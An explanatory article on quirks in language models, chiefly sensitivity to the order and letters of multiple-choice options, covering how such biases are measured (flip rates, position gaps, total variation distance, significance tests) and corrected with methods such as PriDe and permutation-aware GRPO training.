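# Quirks and biases in language models: how probing finds, measures and corrects them

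## What a systematic quirk is and how probing measures it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. People use these programs to answer questions, summarise documents, compare job applicants and grade the output of other programs. A quirk is a repeatable tendency in a model's output that neither the task nor the content of the input justifies. A model's answers mostly depend on the question and the material supplied with it, as they should, but they also shift with irrelevant features such as the order of the options, the position of a document in the prompt or the wording of a request. Some models also have habits that users didn't ask for, such as choosing 17 when asked for a random number or putting goblins in metaphors.

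*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, two OpenAI models of the time, on a common-sense question: "Most items in retail stores are what even when they are on sale?" The options were overpriced, purchase, expensive, park and buying. Both models switched between "overpriced" and "expensive" depending on the order of the options, even though the order has no bearing on which answer is correct.

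A changed answer doesn't by itself show a quirk, because the model might have answered differently on a second try with the options in the same order. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, checked this on three closed OpenAI models with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Reordering the options changed 1.6% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, and asking again in the same order changed 1.7%. For GPT-6 Luna the figures were 21.0% and 16.8%. Counting only the reordered answers would suggest a 21% order effect for Luna, but repeating the question unchanged produces four fifths as many changes. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a test of the decision model Jev on political science data, the order effect was much larger than the noise. Identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, while swapping the two items changed the winner in 8.5 to 8.8% of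 pairs.

Lack of knowledge is the other rival explanation. A model that does not know the answer will often be wrong, but ignorance alone doesn't explain why its errors would follow the order of the options. Some wrong answers stay the same however the options are ordered. Ignorance does, however, leave room for a quirk to affect the answer. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that order sensitivity requires both uncertainty between the top two or three options and a bias towards certain positions. To test for uncertainty, they asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models said "yes" for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. That figure would be stronger evidence alongside the same figure for questions whose answers did not change with the order.

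Ok and colleagues have better evidence, from 41 openly available models. They measured the probability gap between the two leading options in the original order, then checked which answers changed when they rotated the options. In a random pair of questions, one whose answer changed and one whose answer stayed the same, the question whose answer changed had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The pattern held, at 76%, even among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so accuracy alone does not explain it. Whether the uncertainty causes the changes is still an open question.

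### What a model computes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. The division is finer than it looks. In most models "17" with a space before it and "17" without one are different tokens with very different probabilities, so Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models pick random numbers, had to add up both spellings. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token it knows and turns the scores into next-token probabilities:

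$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Software then draws the next token from these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider chooses. At $T=1$ the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures make the most probable token even more likely, so a 60/40 split between two tokens becomes about 69/31 at $T=0.5$. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

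Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all random variation. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) warn in *Same Evidence, Different Answer* that commercial services may contain other sources of randomness. Ansari ran the same models with greedy decoding on two machines that store numbers in different formats, and the top answer matched in 117 of 125 cases. In the other eight, the leading answers were nearly tied and a rounding difference determined which came first.

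Log-odds help show why near-ties matter so much. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73% and about 3 at 95%. Suppose that the content of the retail question favours "overpriced" over "expensive" by 0.3 in log-odds, and that whichever word comes first gains 0.5. With "overpriced" first, the total is 0.8, so the probability of choosing it is 69%. With "expensive" first, the total is −0.2, so the probability falls to 45% and the answer changes. For a question with a content advantage of 3, the same position effect moves the probability between 97% and 92%, and the answer does not change. Real models need not add the two contributions so neatly, but the arithmetic shows how a constant bias can change the answers to hard questions without affecting the answers to easy ones.

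Models also differ in their training. A base model has learned only to predict text, and instruction tuning then trains it to answer requests. A base model given only a question may continue with more questions, so experimenters usually show it a pattern to complete. Ansari's prompt for base models gave two example requests for a random number, answered 4 and 9, before the real request. Such answered examples are called few-shot examples, and a prompt without any is called zero-shot.

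Reasoning models, or thinking models, write a long reasoning text before the answer. Chain-of-thought prompting asks an ordinary model to write out its steps, which produces a shorter reasoning text. Both make measurement harder because the first token is no longer the answer. At the point where Ansari wanted to read off a number, Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, assigned a probability of 0.99965 to a marker that opens the reasoning text. He switched the reasoning off, which made the measurement possible but left the model's default mode untested.

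### Behavioural probing

Behavioural probing examines only the model's inputs and outputs. The experimenter decides which feature of the input should not matter, changes only that feature, repeats the request, and compares the outputs.

Researchers can easily misjudge which changes to a question should leave the answer unchanged. Paruchuri and colleagues shuffled the images in questions about sets of pictures, then noticed that 52 of the 70 questions they had taken from one test set referred to image positions. Reordering the images should change the answer to a question about the second image, so they dropped those 52 questions.

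Changing only one feature also takes care. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) separates three positional features of a task in which the model rates the sentiment of a sentence from 1 to 5. One probe reverses the meaning of the numbers in both the instructions and the examples, so that 1 means very positive. Another reorders the 25 examples, and a third moves them relative to the sentence under test. Each probe leaves the other two features at their base values. In an ordinary multiple-choice prompt, the first position always has the letter A, so a preference for the position can't be distinguished from a preference for the letter. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) separates the two by replacing the letters with symbols that have no natural order. The model it tested still chose the first of four positions for 36.1% of its answers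 on a cybersecurity test, compared with 34.8% with letters and 25% under an even spread, so the letter A was not the source of its preference.

Repetition supplies the noise level. Paruchuri and colleagues asked each question in six different orders, then six times in one order, and subtracted:

$$\Delta_{\text{order}} = \text{FlipRate}_{\text{different orders}} - \text{FlipRate}_{\text{same order}}$$

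The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes at least once. On a set of medical image questions, Google's Gemini-Pro 3.1 had a flip rate of 10% across orders and 3% within one order. The smaller Gemini-Flash 3 had rates of 14% across orders and 10% within one, so most of its apparent order sensitivity could have been noise. Subtracting the within-order rate from the across-order rate gives an estimate of order sensitivity for the whole set, but doesn't show whether any single flip came from order or noise.

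The ideal that all these comparisons test against has a compact form. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, write a prompt as a question $q$ plus $K$ segments (options or documents) in an order $\pi$:

$$x_\pi = \phi(q, s_{\pi(1)}, \ldots, s_{\pi(K)})$$

where $\phi$ is the template that joins the pieces into one text. Permutation invariance requires, for any two orders $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

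$$\sum_{x} M(f(x_\pi), y^*) \approx \sum_{x} M(f(x_{\pi'}), y^*)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y^*$ the correct answer and $M$ a score, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This condition concerns totals. A model could satisfy it while changing its answer to half the questions, provided that as many turned right as turned wrong. The stricter condition applies to every single question:

$$P(y \mid x_\pi) = P(y \mid x_{\pi'}) \quad \text{for every answer } y$$

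with $y$ standing for the content of an answer and not its letter. McIlroy-Young, Olson and Brown (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, use the term order dependency for failures in this stricter spirit: the output changes when parts of the input swap places, although both versions mean the same. For quirks that have nothing to do with order, something else must take the place of the second order. A request for a random number implies equal probabilities, which give a fixed reference. A verbal habit has no ideal frequency, so the comparison has to be with another model or an earlier version.

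### Internal probing

Behavioural probing shows that an output depends on a feature, and how strongly. It reveals little about how the dependence arises, a limit that Ok and colleagues state about their own results. Internal probing examines the activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes at each layer between input and output.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. To build one for position, a researcher runs a thousand prompts through the model, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and labels each prompt by whether the correct option came first. Training then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for "first" and negative otherwise. If the probe also works on new prompts, the layer holds the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. That does not show that the information affects the answer. This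 limitation is especially serious for position, because a model has to track word order to process text at all, so a probe that finds position is almost no evidence of bias.

Activation edits go further by changing the model's activations. The researcher runs the retail question with "overpriced" first and saves the activations at one layer, then runs it with "expensive" first and pastes in the saved numbers. If the answer switches back to the one from the first run, that layer carries at least part of the effect. Ok and colleagues cite two related methods that researchers have used against option bias: pruning particular nodes of the network, and altering the output of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. An edit can still mislead, because the effect may also arise through a part of the network that the edit left unchanged, and a large edit can push the network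 into a state that no real prompt would produce. Internal probing also needs access to the model's weights, which outside researchers lack for most commercial models.

Collecting more data does not fix every flaw in a comparison. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data could determine it. *JEV versus LLMs* points out that a thousand pairs, each shown in only one order, cannot identify a position effect, because the first slot may win more often only because the better items were placed there. Showing each pair in both orders solves that problem, but some biases of AI judges cannot be identified from any number of comparisons.

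### Three measures

In an invented example, an experimenter gives a model a test of 100 questions with four options each. The experimenter asks every question four times, rotating the options so that the correct one appears once in each position. The model answers 60 questions correctly every time, gives the same wrong answer every time on 10, and changes its answer on 30. The flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the answer changes, is therefore 30%.

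Of those thirty questions, the model answers 18 correctly when the right option comes first, 12 when it comes second, 9 when it comes third and 12 when it comes last. Adding the sixty stable ones gives accuracies of 78, 72, 69 and 72%. The position gap is the highest minus the lowest, here 9 points. Ok and colleagues prove the general relation. Accuracy at position $j$ is

$$A_j = SC + FL \cdot h_j$$

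where $SC$ is the share of questions always answered correctly, $FL$ the flip rate and $h_j$ the accuracy on the changing questions alone. In the example $h_j$ runs from 0.30 to 0.60, and $0.30 \times (0.60 - 0.30) = 0.09$. The gap can therefore never exceed the flip rate, and it can be zero when the flip rate is high.

Flip rates from different studies are rarely directly comparable, partly because testing more orders gives an answer more chances to change. Ok and colleagues found a mean flip rate of 47.2% when they tried all 24 orders of four options, against 37.7% with four rotations. Flip rates also depend on difficulty. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that Laya, another decision model, changed its answer on 19.7% of English questions and on 36.4% of those in other languages, where it was close to guessing. High accuracy limits how high the flip rate can be. If a model answers 100 questions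 in four orders each and gets 98% of the 400 answers right, it has made eight errors. Every question whose answer changes includes at least one error, so at most eight questions can change. This fits a result by Tamba, cited in *Bits or permutations?* (2026), that position bias was statistically detectable only at base accuracies between roughly 60% and 95%.

Total variation distance works on probabilities instead of final answers. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

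$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

and it runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. Say one order gives three options the probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and another gives the same options 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10. The differences are 0.08, 0.08 and 0, so the distance is 0.08. The top answer has changed all the same. A shift from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.60 and 0.40 has a distance of 0.35 and changes no answer. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) gives both measures for Jev. On a set of questions to be sorted by type, reordering the categories moved the probabilities by 0.168 on average and changed 20% of the answers; repeating an identical request moved them by 0.042.

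### How large a gap chance produces

A distance cannot be negative, so random errors push its estimate above zero even when the true distance is zero. Ansari ran his analysis on 200,000 draws from a cryptographic random number generator and got a total variation distance of 0.0040 from uniform, where the true value should be zero. The position gap is inflated even more, because it is calculated from the highest and lowest of several noisy figures.

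Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% wherever the correct item stands, and an experimenter tests five positions with 500 fresh questions each. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205$$

or 2.05 points. The largest and the smallest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lie 2.33 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected gap is about 4.8 points for a model with no position bias whatsoever. One experiment in twenty would show more than 7.9. With only two positions the average chance gap falls to 2.3 points, which is another reason not to compare gaps from studies with different designs.

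Most experimenters, however, reuse their questions. Li and colleagues tested the same 500 questions at five document positions, so the 4.8-point gap expected by chance with fresh questions is too large a benchmark for gaps like the two to three points they report for the largest models in English. With fresh questions, one position could get an easier set by luck, whereas a hard shared question lowers all five accuracies together and leaves the differences between them unchanged. If $\sigma$ is the standard error at one position and $\rho$ the correlation between right-or-wrong results at two positions, the variance of the difference between their accuracies is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. The expected gap therefore shrinks by the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At 70% accuracy, a correlation of 0.8 means that about 42 of the 500 questions are answered correctly at only one of the two positions, and the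 expected gap drops from 4.8 points to 2.1.

A paired test ignores every question with the same result in both positions. McNemar's test, which *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) applies to law-school admission questions with shuffled options, uses only the questions that changed between right and wrong, and measures whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Suppose 42 of 500 questions have different results in the first and last positions. If 25 are right only in the first position and 17 only in the last, accuracy differs by 1.6 points, and coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 28% of the time. If the split is 30 to 12, accuracy differs by 3.6 points and the probability falls to about 0.8%. If the results were treated as coming from two independent sets of questions, the same 3.6 points would have a probability of about 21% and would not be statistically significant.

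With five positions, picking the best and worst after seeing the results and running McNemar's test on those two brings back the inflation from picking extremes. A safer method is to randomly shuffle the five right-or-wrong marks within each question, recompute the gap between the best and worst positions, and repeat this several thousand times. Shuffling preserves each question's difficulty and breaks only the link to position. The share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one is the probability of seeing such a gap if position made no difference. Run-to-run noise needs no separate correction here, since it too would scatter the marks over the positions without regard to order.

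## Multiple-choice questions: the position and letter of the answer

The simplest way to test a multiple-choice exam for order effects is to put every correct answer in the same position. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) did this with MMLU, using each position from A to D in turn. LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, scored 68.2% when the correct answers were all at A and 41.2% when they were all at D. GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, did best at C (74.2%) and worst at D (60.9%). It led LLaMA-30B by 14 points on the original exam but trailed it by 3 points when every correct answer was at A.

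The favoured position varied by model. Falcon-40B-Instruct, another open model, scored 38.3% when the correct answer was at A and 69.1% when it was at D. Zheng and colleagues studied 20 models and found no common pattern, even among the four sizes of LLaMA, which Meta trained on the same data. They suspect that the data, its order and the size of the model interact, but the cause of any one model's preference remains unknown.

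### Separating the letter from the position

The answer-moving test changes an answer's letter and position together, so Zheng and colleagues used two more tests to separate the effects of the two. In one, they shuffled the labels, so that the options might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom. In the other, they deleted the labels and had the model choose an option by its text.

They measured bias by recall. The recall for A is the share of questions with the correct answer at A that the model gets right, and the other letters work the same way. An unbiased model should have four roughly equal recalls $r_i$, so their standard deviation measures the bias:

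$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}(r_i-\bar r)^2}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this figure was 5.5 points in the ordinary format. Shuffling the labels makes each letter appear equally often in every position, so a preference for a position affects all four letters equally and does not contribute to the figure, which barely fell, to 5.1. Without labels, only position can make a difference, and the figure was 1.0. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was 3.3 in the ordinary format, 3.7 with shuffled labels and 0.6 without. So GPT-3.5-turbo mostly had a letter bias, which Zheng and colleagues call token bias.

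The label-free test left no single token to score in the open models, so Zheng and colleagues compared the probability of each option's full text, adjusted for its length. This change in scoring could explain part of the drop in those models. Shuffling the labels avoids that problem but makes the exam look odd, and GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.2% to 63.9%.

Position mattered more in some other models. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced position bias without the option labels. In Llama-2-70B, removing the labels slightly increased the spread on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which suggests that its letter bias and position bias had partly cancelled out. A small position gap in the ordinary format can therefore hide two larger biases in opposite directions.

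Changing the labels does not reliably reduce the bias. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the numbers 1 to 4 lowered the spread from 5.5 to 3.8, while lower-case letters raised it to 6.8 and letters in brackets to 8.1. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) found a different ranking in *SATA-BENCH*, a test with several correct answers per question. Averaged over three models, the spread was 7.4 with capital letters, 10.2 with numbers and 11.6 with lower-case letters. Zheng and colleagues also told GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, but the spread rose to 6.1. Removing the labels altogether usually lowered accuracy. Zheng and colleagues instead corrected the probabilities after the model had produced them.

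### PriDe: estimating the preference and dividing it out

Their method, PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), treats each observed probability as a product. One factor is the model's prior for a letter, meaning how much probability the letter gets regardless of its text. The other is what the model makes of the text itself. Let $d_i$ be the $i$-th letter and $o_{I(i)}$ the text next to it when the options stand in order $I$. For a question $q$,

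$$P_{\text{obs}}(d_i \mid q, I) = \frac{1}{Z_I}\; P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q)\; P_{\text{content}}(o_{I(i)} \mid q)$$

where $Z_I$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this is the same assumption as in the retail example earlier, where the first place added a fixed amount to the log-odds.

To isolate the prior, PriDe puts the question to the model in four cyclic orders, moving every text one place along each time. After four rounds, each text has stood next to each letter exactly once. The average of the logarithms for one letter is then

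$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{I}\ln P_{\text{obs}}(d_i \mid q, I) = \ln P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q) + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\ln P_{\text{content}}(o_j \mid q) + C$$

The middle term is the same for A, B, C and D because it contains all four texts whichever letter the left side refers to. The constant $C$, which collects the $Z_I$, is also the same for every letter, so any difference between the letters' averages must come from the prior. Exponentiating the four averages and rescaling them to add up to one gives the prior for that question without using the correct answer.

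An invented question with two options shows that this works. The letters A and B have priors of 0.6 and 0.4, and the two texts have content probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In the first order, the products are 0.42 for A and 0.12 for B, which rescale to 0.778 and 0.222. With the texts swapped, they are 0.18 and 0.28, which rescale to 0.391 and 0.609. Averaging the logarithms is equivalent to taking the square root of the product of each letter's two rescaled probabilities, which gives 0.552 for A and 0.368 for B. These rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, the original priors. A plain average would have given 0.585 for A.

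PriDe does this for a small random sample of the exam, say 5% of the questions, and averages the priors it finds. The model answers each of the remaining questions once, in the original order, and PriDe divides by the averaged prior:

$$P_{\text{debiased}}(o_i \mid q) \propto \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(d_i \mid q)}{\bar{P}_{\text{prior}}(d_i)}$$

Suppose the averaged prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the other letters, and that on a new question the model gives A to D the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.25, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Divided by their sum of 3.75, these become 0.33, 0.40, 0.13 and 0.13, so the choice moves from A to B. If the model had given A 0.8 and B 0.1, the ratios would have been 2.0 and 0.5, and the choice would have stayed at A. In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues likewise found that PriDe mostly changed low-confidence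 answers, and that the new choice was usually one of the original top two.

The method takes little computation. With four options and a 5% sample, the model runs an average of 1.15 times per question, compared with four times when averaging over the cyclic orders on every question and 24 times when using all possible orders. The saving shrinks when a provider hides the probabilities. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues had to draw 100 answers to approximate a single distribution.

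PriDe doesn't distinguish letter bias from position bias. In the cyclic orders the letter A always stands first, so the prior contains both, and dividing by it removes both. (Contextual calibration, an older correction that estimates a similar prior from an input without content, belongs with prompt wording below.)

The method depends on the prior being stable across questions. If a model favours A in chemistry and C in law, dividing by the average prior corrects neither bias. Zheng and colleagues' most convincing evidence for stability is that a prior estimated on one group of MMLU subjects still reduced the bias on other groups and on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different, and they recommend estimating the prior again when the material changes. They also found that the estimate hardly changed whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions, but this is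 weak evidence, because an average of very different priors would also stabilise as the sample grew.

### The first token and the written answer

For the open models, all these figures came from the first token of the reply. The software took whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as that token, whether or not the model would have written a letter there. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, argued that this method exaggerates the bias of chat models. A reply may begin "Sure!" and name its choice at the end of the sentence. The software still picks the most probable letter at the first token, but that letter may not match the answer the user reads.

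Researchers asked four instruction-tuned models for a single letter and compared the first token with the written reply. They used a classifier trained on about 2,000 hand-labelled answers to read the replies. The two answers differed on 10.2% of questions for Mistral-7B, 35.3% for Llama-2-13B, 51.4% for Llama-2-7B and 56.8% for Gemma-7B. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. Some of the mismatch was trivial, since Llama 2 starts its replies with a space and Gemma usually starts by repeating the word "Answer". Using the second or third token instead helped slightly, but the written answers remained more stable.

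To measure stability, Wang and colleagues shuffled the options several times and computed the entropy of the answers. The entropy is 0 when the answer never changes and 0.81 bits when three answers out of four agree. Llama-2-7B averaged 1.04 bits when its answer was read from the first token and 0.68 when it was read from the written answer. Gemma averaged 0.87 and 0.56. In both models, the written answers were less biased than first-token answers corrected with PriDe. Mistral-7B, whose answers usually did begin with a letter, had an entropy of 0.52 by either method, and PriDe lowered its bias further.

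Part of the early bias was therefore an artefact of measurement, especially in models that don't start their answers with a letter. But entropies of 0.52 to 0.68 are far from zero, so shuffling the options also changed many written answers. The objection also applies less to the GPT-3.5-turbo figures, because Zheng and colleagues scored the token that the model actually wrote.

### Newer models and other languages

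Li and colleagues repeated the answer-moving test on eight models, from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. They ran the models at temperature 0 and scored the label in each answer. Each run included every MMLU question four times, with the correct answer once each at A, B, C and D, for a total of 56,168 items. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the gaps between positions combine letter bias and position bias.

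The English runs used four prompt styles: direct answer or chain-of-thought, each with no examples or with five. The Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish runs used chain-of-thought prompting without examples on a smaller set of 1,425 questions, or 5,700 items per run. None of these runs used a thinking mode. The table gives the position gaps in points.

| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Chain of thought, no examples | Chain of thought, five examples | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
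|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
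| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias, but in English most of that trend comes from one model, Qwen3-1.7B. Its gap averages 20.7 points over the four English prompts, while the other seven models average between 3.8 and 8.2, with no clear relation to size. Qwen3-32B has a smaller average gap than any other model, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. With direct answers and no examples, Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B.

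Chain-of-thought prompting has a clearer effect. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt without examples lowered the gap in six of the eight models, left GPT-5.2's unchanged and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 to 3.4. Worked examples have a less predictable effect. Five examples without reasoning raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points, almost entirely because its accuracy collapsed when the correct answer moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suspect that the examples introduce their own bias, for instance if their correct answers favour some letters. Zheng and colleagues had already found that LLaMA-30B avoided C without examples but favoured it when given five.

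A model with a small gap in English can have a large one in another language. Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. By the chance calculation in the previous section, an unbiased model would have an average gap of at most two or three points on 1,425 questions. Qwen3-235B's gap of 1.3 in Arabic could therefore be due to chance, but GPT-5.2's 20.8 in Chinese is far above that range.

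Li and colleagues describe thinking models as "nearly immune to position bias", but they tested the thinking mode of only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, in both the multiple-choice and long-document halves of their study. Thinking shrank DeepSeek-V3.2's gap. DeepSeek-V4's gap was only 1.5 points before thinking, and its accuracy fell in thinking mode, perhaps because it overthought easy questions. These results can't support a claim about thinking models in general, because both models come from one developer and one had little bias to begin with. GPT-5.2's gaps of 8.1 and 20.8 show that a large model can still have a large gap when it writes out its steps. They don't refute the claim about thinking models, though, because Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 without extended thinking.

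Xu and colleagues provide more direct counter-evidence from tests of 27 models, including several reasoning models. Their questions have at least two correct answers and up to about 15 options. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's spread in recall across answer letters was 6.6 points without thinking and 18.8 with it. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had a spread of 17.4, while Gemini 2.5 with thinking had the lowest, 4.8. The measure is rough here because the later letters occur only in questions with many options. These come largely from law and biomedicine, so recall for those letters also reflects how hard the subjects are. But this applies equally to Claude with and without thinking, so it doesn't explain why thinking nearly tripled the spread. Human crowd workers had a spread of 15.3 on the same questions, larger than that of most of the large models.

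### Where models put the answer in questions they write

Teachers and test developers also use language models to write multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten models write 200 questions on each of five school subjects and 16 on each of 30 BBC news articles. The model wrote the question, four options and the letter of the correct answer. On the school subjects, Llama models most often put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B and C. Nearly all the models underused D.

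The total variation distance from an even split is the share of correct answers that would have to move for the four letters to be equally common. On the news articles it was 10% for Mistral-7B, 32.5% for Qwen3-4B and 44.5% for Qwen3-30B. Tang and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't necessarily reduce the bias, and their data support little beyond that cautious claim. On the school subjects the two Qwen models tied at 27.5%. The 30B model is also an awkward test of size, since it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Reasoning had mixed effects. Qwen3-30B's thinking version spread the correct answers more evenly than the ordinary version on both tasks, while DeepSeek's reasoning model spread them more evenly on school subjects and less evenly on news.

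These findings are compatible with the small gaps that large models showed in the answering test. A model can use the content of a question to choose an answer, but when it writes a question, the content doesn't determine where the correct answer should go, so even a weak preference can determine its position. Tang and colleagues also ran the models at temperature 0, which can turn a slight preference for B into a long run of Bs.

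Deleting the labels had the opposite effect from the one in GPT-3.5-turbo. Nine of the ten models put the correct option first more often. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so in 55.2% of questions, up from 28.5%. The exception was Gemini-2.5-Flash, which put the correct option third almost half the time. Perhaps models tend to write the answer right after the question, and the letters lead them to follow the pattern of exams, where A is only one of four possible places for the answer, but Tang and colleagues did not test this.

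Classifiers trained on the models' activations at the end of the question, before any option existed, predicted the letter of the correct answer better than chance. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign of implicit planning. The result may have a simpler explanation. The favoured letter varied by subject, with most models leaning towards A in mathematics, so a classifier that detected only the subject would also beat chance.

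Editing the model's activations gives stronger evidence. In Llama-3.2-3B, Tang and colleagues took the average activations for questions with the answer at B, subtracted the average for questions with the answer at A, and added a multiple of the difference while the model was writing the question. Of 200 questions that originally had the answer at A, about 22% switched to B. Adding random vectors of the same length moved the answer in 8 to 10%. But the edit did not always just move the correct answer. In one case it turned a question about the world's largest desert into one about the largest continent, and in another it changed the marked letter but left the options in place, so the marked answer was wrong.

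The bias is much easier to correct than to explain. When told to spread the correct answers roughly evenly over A to D, DeepSeek's reasoning model and Gemini-3-Pro came close to doing so on the news articles, though smaller models still struggled. Shuffling the finished options with a few lines of code would work for any model, except where one option refers to another by its position.

### Training a model to ignore the order

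PriDe leaves the model as it is and adjusts its output. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, changed the model itself. They started from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and a program gives each a reward $r$. The advantage of an answer is

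$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Ordinary GRPO treats the same question with its answer options in two different orders as two unrelated prompts. Suppose a model is sampled eight times on each of five orders, and every answer is correct in four of them and wrong in the fifth. Within each order all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

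Permutation-aware GRPO pools answers from five orders of each question's options, the four cyclic orders and the reverse of the original. It samples eight answers for each order and computes the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all 40. The reward has two main parts, plus small terms for length and format. An answer gets +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, then another +1 if it matches the most common choice among the 40 and −1 if it doesn't. Choices are matched by their text, not their letter. In the example, the 32 correct answers now get +2 each and the eight wrong ones get −2. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong one has an advantage of −2.

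When the most common choice is wrong, the agreement term cancels the reward for correctness. A correct answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 and the most common wrong answer earns −1 + 1 = 0, so training no longer favours the correct one. Doubling the weight of agreement would make training favour the wrong answer. When Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tried the doubled weight on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on a small sample of MMLU dropped from 67.9% to 66.4%.

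They trained three models on MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered inconsistently, then tested them on new questions with the answer options in all 24 possible orders. Consistency is the share of those orders in which a model gives its most common answer. The table shows consistency on the MMLU sample and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | Before training | PriDe | GRPO | Permutation-aware GRPO |
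|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU sample | 68.9% | 69.5% | 77.9% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 40.0% | 49.1% | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU sample | 79.6% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 48.2% | 56.9% | 63.2% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU sample | 86.0% | 84.1% | 91.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 59.9% | 73.1% | 74.3% | 75.1% |

PriDe improved results on GPQA by 9 to 13 points but had almost no effect on the MMLU sample. Ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the gain from training in five of the six rows, and pooling the orders adds another 0.4 to 9.2 points.

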